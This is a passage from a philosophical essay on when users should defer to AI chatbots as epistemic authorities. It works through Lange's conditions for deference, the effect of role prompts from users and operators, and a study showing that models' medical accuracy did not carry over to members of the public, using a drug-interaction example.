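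Lange instead proposes that the user defer to a recognised authority by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference if any of four conditions is met.

The first is a domain mismatch, when the claim lies outside the system's validated domain. If the hospital tested its chatbot on common pairs of drugs, that domain includes the question about simvastatin and clarithromycin, but not whether the patient should give up statins for good, which any cardiologist would expect to answer. She therefore can't infer the validated domain from the job title and needs to know what the hospital tested. If she typed the role into a general-purpose chatbot, she may not know of any validated domain.

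The second condition is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. The patient might notice that the chatbot changes its answer when she rewords the question. She is unlikely to notice that it gives the same warning about azithromycin as about clarithromycin, because she has no reason to ask about both. The hospital can compare thousands of conversations with the pharmacists' records, so it has to do most of the checking.

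The third is disagreement from a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial. Suppose the chatbot says that the combination is safe and an independent source, also right 90% of the time, says that it isn't. On the earlier assumptions, the two opinions cancel out, leaving the patient with her own 60%. She should then ask somebody else before taking the tablets. If the second source is the hospital's pharmacist, who is right 97% of the time, the odds favour the pharmacist by about 3.6 to 1 before the patient's own view is included. A second persona on the same model wouldn't count as an independent source.

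The fourth condition is novel evidence, meaning that the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. The patient may remember that her doctor replaced simvastatin with rosuvastatin last month and that the old box is still in the cupboard. Lange suggests either giving the system the new information and asking again, or weighing it against the system's conclusion. Giving a chatbot new information is easy, but a patient who doesn't know that kidney disease is relevant won't think to mention it.

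All four conditions depend on the user noticing something, and a user who knows very little may notice nothing. This would be dangerous if the default were to defer to any chatbot, but Lange's default applies only to systems that have already qualified as authorities, with sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to detect problems. Lange thinks few current systems easily meet these requirements. Clinically validated tools that read medical images within a narrow domain come close. A general-purpose chatbot told to be a cardiologist is far from meeting them, so failing to find a reason to doubt it doesn't give the patient a reason to defer to it.

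Lange calls this a total-evidence view, but the procedure looks a lot like preemption with exceptions. If none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, whatever she thought beforehand. Someone who weighed her own opinion would be less confident after a disagreement even when none of the conditions held. Lange's view differs from Zagzebski's mainly in that the user has to keep her own reasons available to recognise an exception.

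That requirement matters more for the pharmacist than for the patient. Lange thinks that specialists who always accept a system's output may gradually lose the skill to check it, and that conditional deference keeps them practising. If the pharmacist's accuracy fell from 97% to 85% because she had stopped thinking about interactions, the chatbot at 90% might become an authority for her without having improved, and she would be less able to catch its errors.

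### When the user writes the role

A patient who tells a chatbot "You are a board-certified cardiologist" and then trusts its answer as a cardiologist's is relying on a credential she supplied herself. The prompt gives her no reason to consider the chatbot more reliable unless she has evidence that such prompts improve chatbots' answers.

A patient may have evidence that favors one role prompt over others. If a pharmacist compared several prompts on questions with known answers and recommended the best one, that comparison would give a patient using it a reason to prefer it. She would have no such reason to prefer a prompt whose job title was chosen because it sounded impressive.

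The problem gets worse if the user also puts an opinion into the role. Someone who would rather not take statins could ask for "a cardiologist who thinks statins are overprescribed". This takes one sentence with a chatbot, whereas finding a human doctor who shares your opinion takes time and may fail. Suppose a patient is right 60% of the time on her own, and the persona simply repeats whatever she already believes. If she treats its agreement as the independent opinion of a source that is right 90% of the time, she will be about 93% confident in her answers, but they will still be right only 60% of the time.

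Users can write more useful instructions than a job title. "Ask me about my other medicines and my kidneys before you answer" could lead the model to account for facts that the patient would have left out. "Say what would change your advice" might help her recognise Lange's fourth condition. Both instructions address a way the answer could go wrong, though the model may follow them badly and neither makes it an authority.

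### When an operator writes the role

A patient on a hospital's website may see only the words "Ask our heart specialist" and not the chatbot's role prompt, which may limit the subjects it discusses or tell it to favour the hospital's own services. She can't apply Lange's first condition by reading a prompt the hospital doesn't show her. Even if she could read it, she probably couldn't predict how it would affect the chatbot's advice about simvastatin.

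It is circular for a user to defer to a role she wrote herself, but an operator's role comes from somebody who may know more about the system than she does. A patient would see the same heading whether the hospital chose the prompt after months of testing or copied it from a website that morning, so she has to rely on what the hospital discloses about its tests and on its general trustworthiness. A statement such as "Pharmacists tested this service on common pairs of medicines in May. It has not been tested for people with kidney disease" would help her more than the full text of the prompt.

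The two cases can also combine. If the hospital's chatbot accepts instructions from users, the patient may add her own role to the operator's, for example by asking the heart specialist to answer as a nutritionist. The hospital's tests then no longer cover the exact system she is using. The operator could prevent this by refusing such instructions or including them in the tests.

### Whether an instruction can confer authority

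A source is an authority for someone only if it is substantially better placed than she is to judge the question. An instruction to act as an expert gives a model no new evidence or training, so it doesn't improve the model's position and can't make the model an authority.

The second step is true of what the model has learned, but it isn't quite true of the answers users receive. A patient who is right 60% of the time would do better to trust herself than a model that is right 55% of the time. If prompting the model as a cardiologist raised its accuracy to 90%, she would do much better to trust the model. The role would have brought out an ability the model already had, but it would also have made the deployed system an authority for her. None of the main experiments on expert roles found a gain this large that held across models, so the case is mostly theoretical.

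A narrower version of the argument, that an instruction can't confer epistemic authority merely by declaring it, avoids the problem. Political authority, which Raz began with, can be conferred this way. A government can make someone a judge by appointing her, and her rulings bind people from that day even if she is a poor lawyer. But a statement about simvastatin is no more likely to be true because someone has declared the speaker a cardiologist.

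The best argument for deferring to a role-prompted model is that its role can show it has been validated, as it would if hospitals gave the cardiologist persona only to chatbots that had passed their tests. The persona wouldn't teach a chatbot any cardiology, just as a badge doesn't teach a pharmacist any pharmacology, but customers reasonably look for the badge because pharmacies give badges to people who have qualified.

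Patients would need a way to tell the hospital's persona from one that anyone could type before they could rely on such a mark. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose that trust in AI agents should depend on demonstrated competence, robust falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour, with technical systems that track where information comes from. A role prompt is not evidence of any of these qualities, but a hospital could link a role to a public record of evidence for them.

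Even then, a job title is imprecise, because it covers far more than the hospital is likely to have tested. Patients could judge more accurately when to rely on the answers if the model were called a "medicine interaction checker". The cardiologist persona might still be worth keeping if patients found it easier to talk to, but they should also be given the narrower description.

### Whether the model's competence reaches the user

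The arithmetic so far depends on the assumption that if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, a patient who defers to it will be too. An experiment with members of the public gives reason to doubt this. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten, and asked them to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as looking after themselves at home or calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any source.

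When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. These participants did no better than the control group on either measure.

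In the conversations, participants often left out details that the models needed, and they didn't always adopt a model's correct suggestions. The first problem resembles Lange's fourth condition, because the user had evidence that the model hadn't considered. The second is partly a lack of deference, but a model might mention several possible conditions in one conversation, so even a participant who had decided to believe it would have had to work out which to report.

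On Jäger's definition, an authority must be able to help a particular person reach her goal. A model may identify a condition 95% of the time when it receives a complete description, yet leave its users no better off than people with a search engine. Such a model doesn't seem to be an authority for those users. It may be better able to help a doctor, who needs it less but knows which symptoms to report and which suggestions to take seriously.

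The models alone, however, were right about the course of action only 56.3% of the time, so participants who passed on every detail and followed every recommendation could still have expected to be wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Better communication would have helped them somewhat, but complete deference would have been a mistake.

The experiment is a limited guide to current chatbots. The models were old when the results appeared, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were acting out scenarios, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. Bean and colleagues also didn't compare expert roles with a baseline, so their results don't show whether a cardiologist persona would have drawn out more information or only made participants more willing to believe an answer to an incomplete question.

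A hospital could measure how often its chatbot answers patients correctly by having patients, rather than pharmacists, type the test questions. Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time when the question includes both drugs and the patient's kidney function, and 50% of the time otherwise. If only 60% of patients include all of this, those who believe every answer will be right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of the time. If a revised prompt made the chatbot ask for missing facts, and 90% of patients then supplied them, the figure would rise to 86% without any improvement in the model's knowledge of pharmacology.
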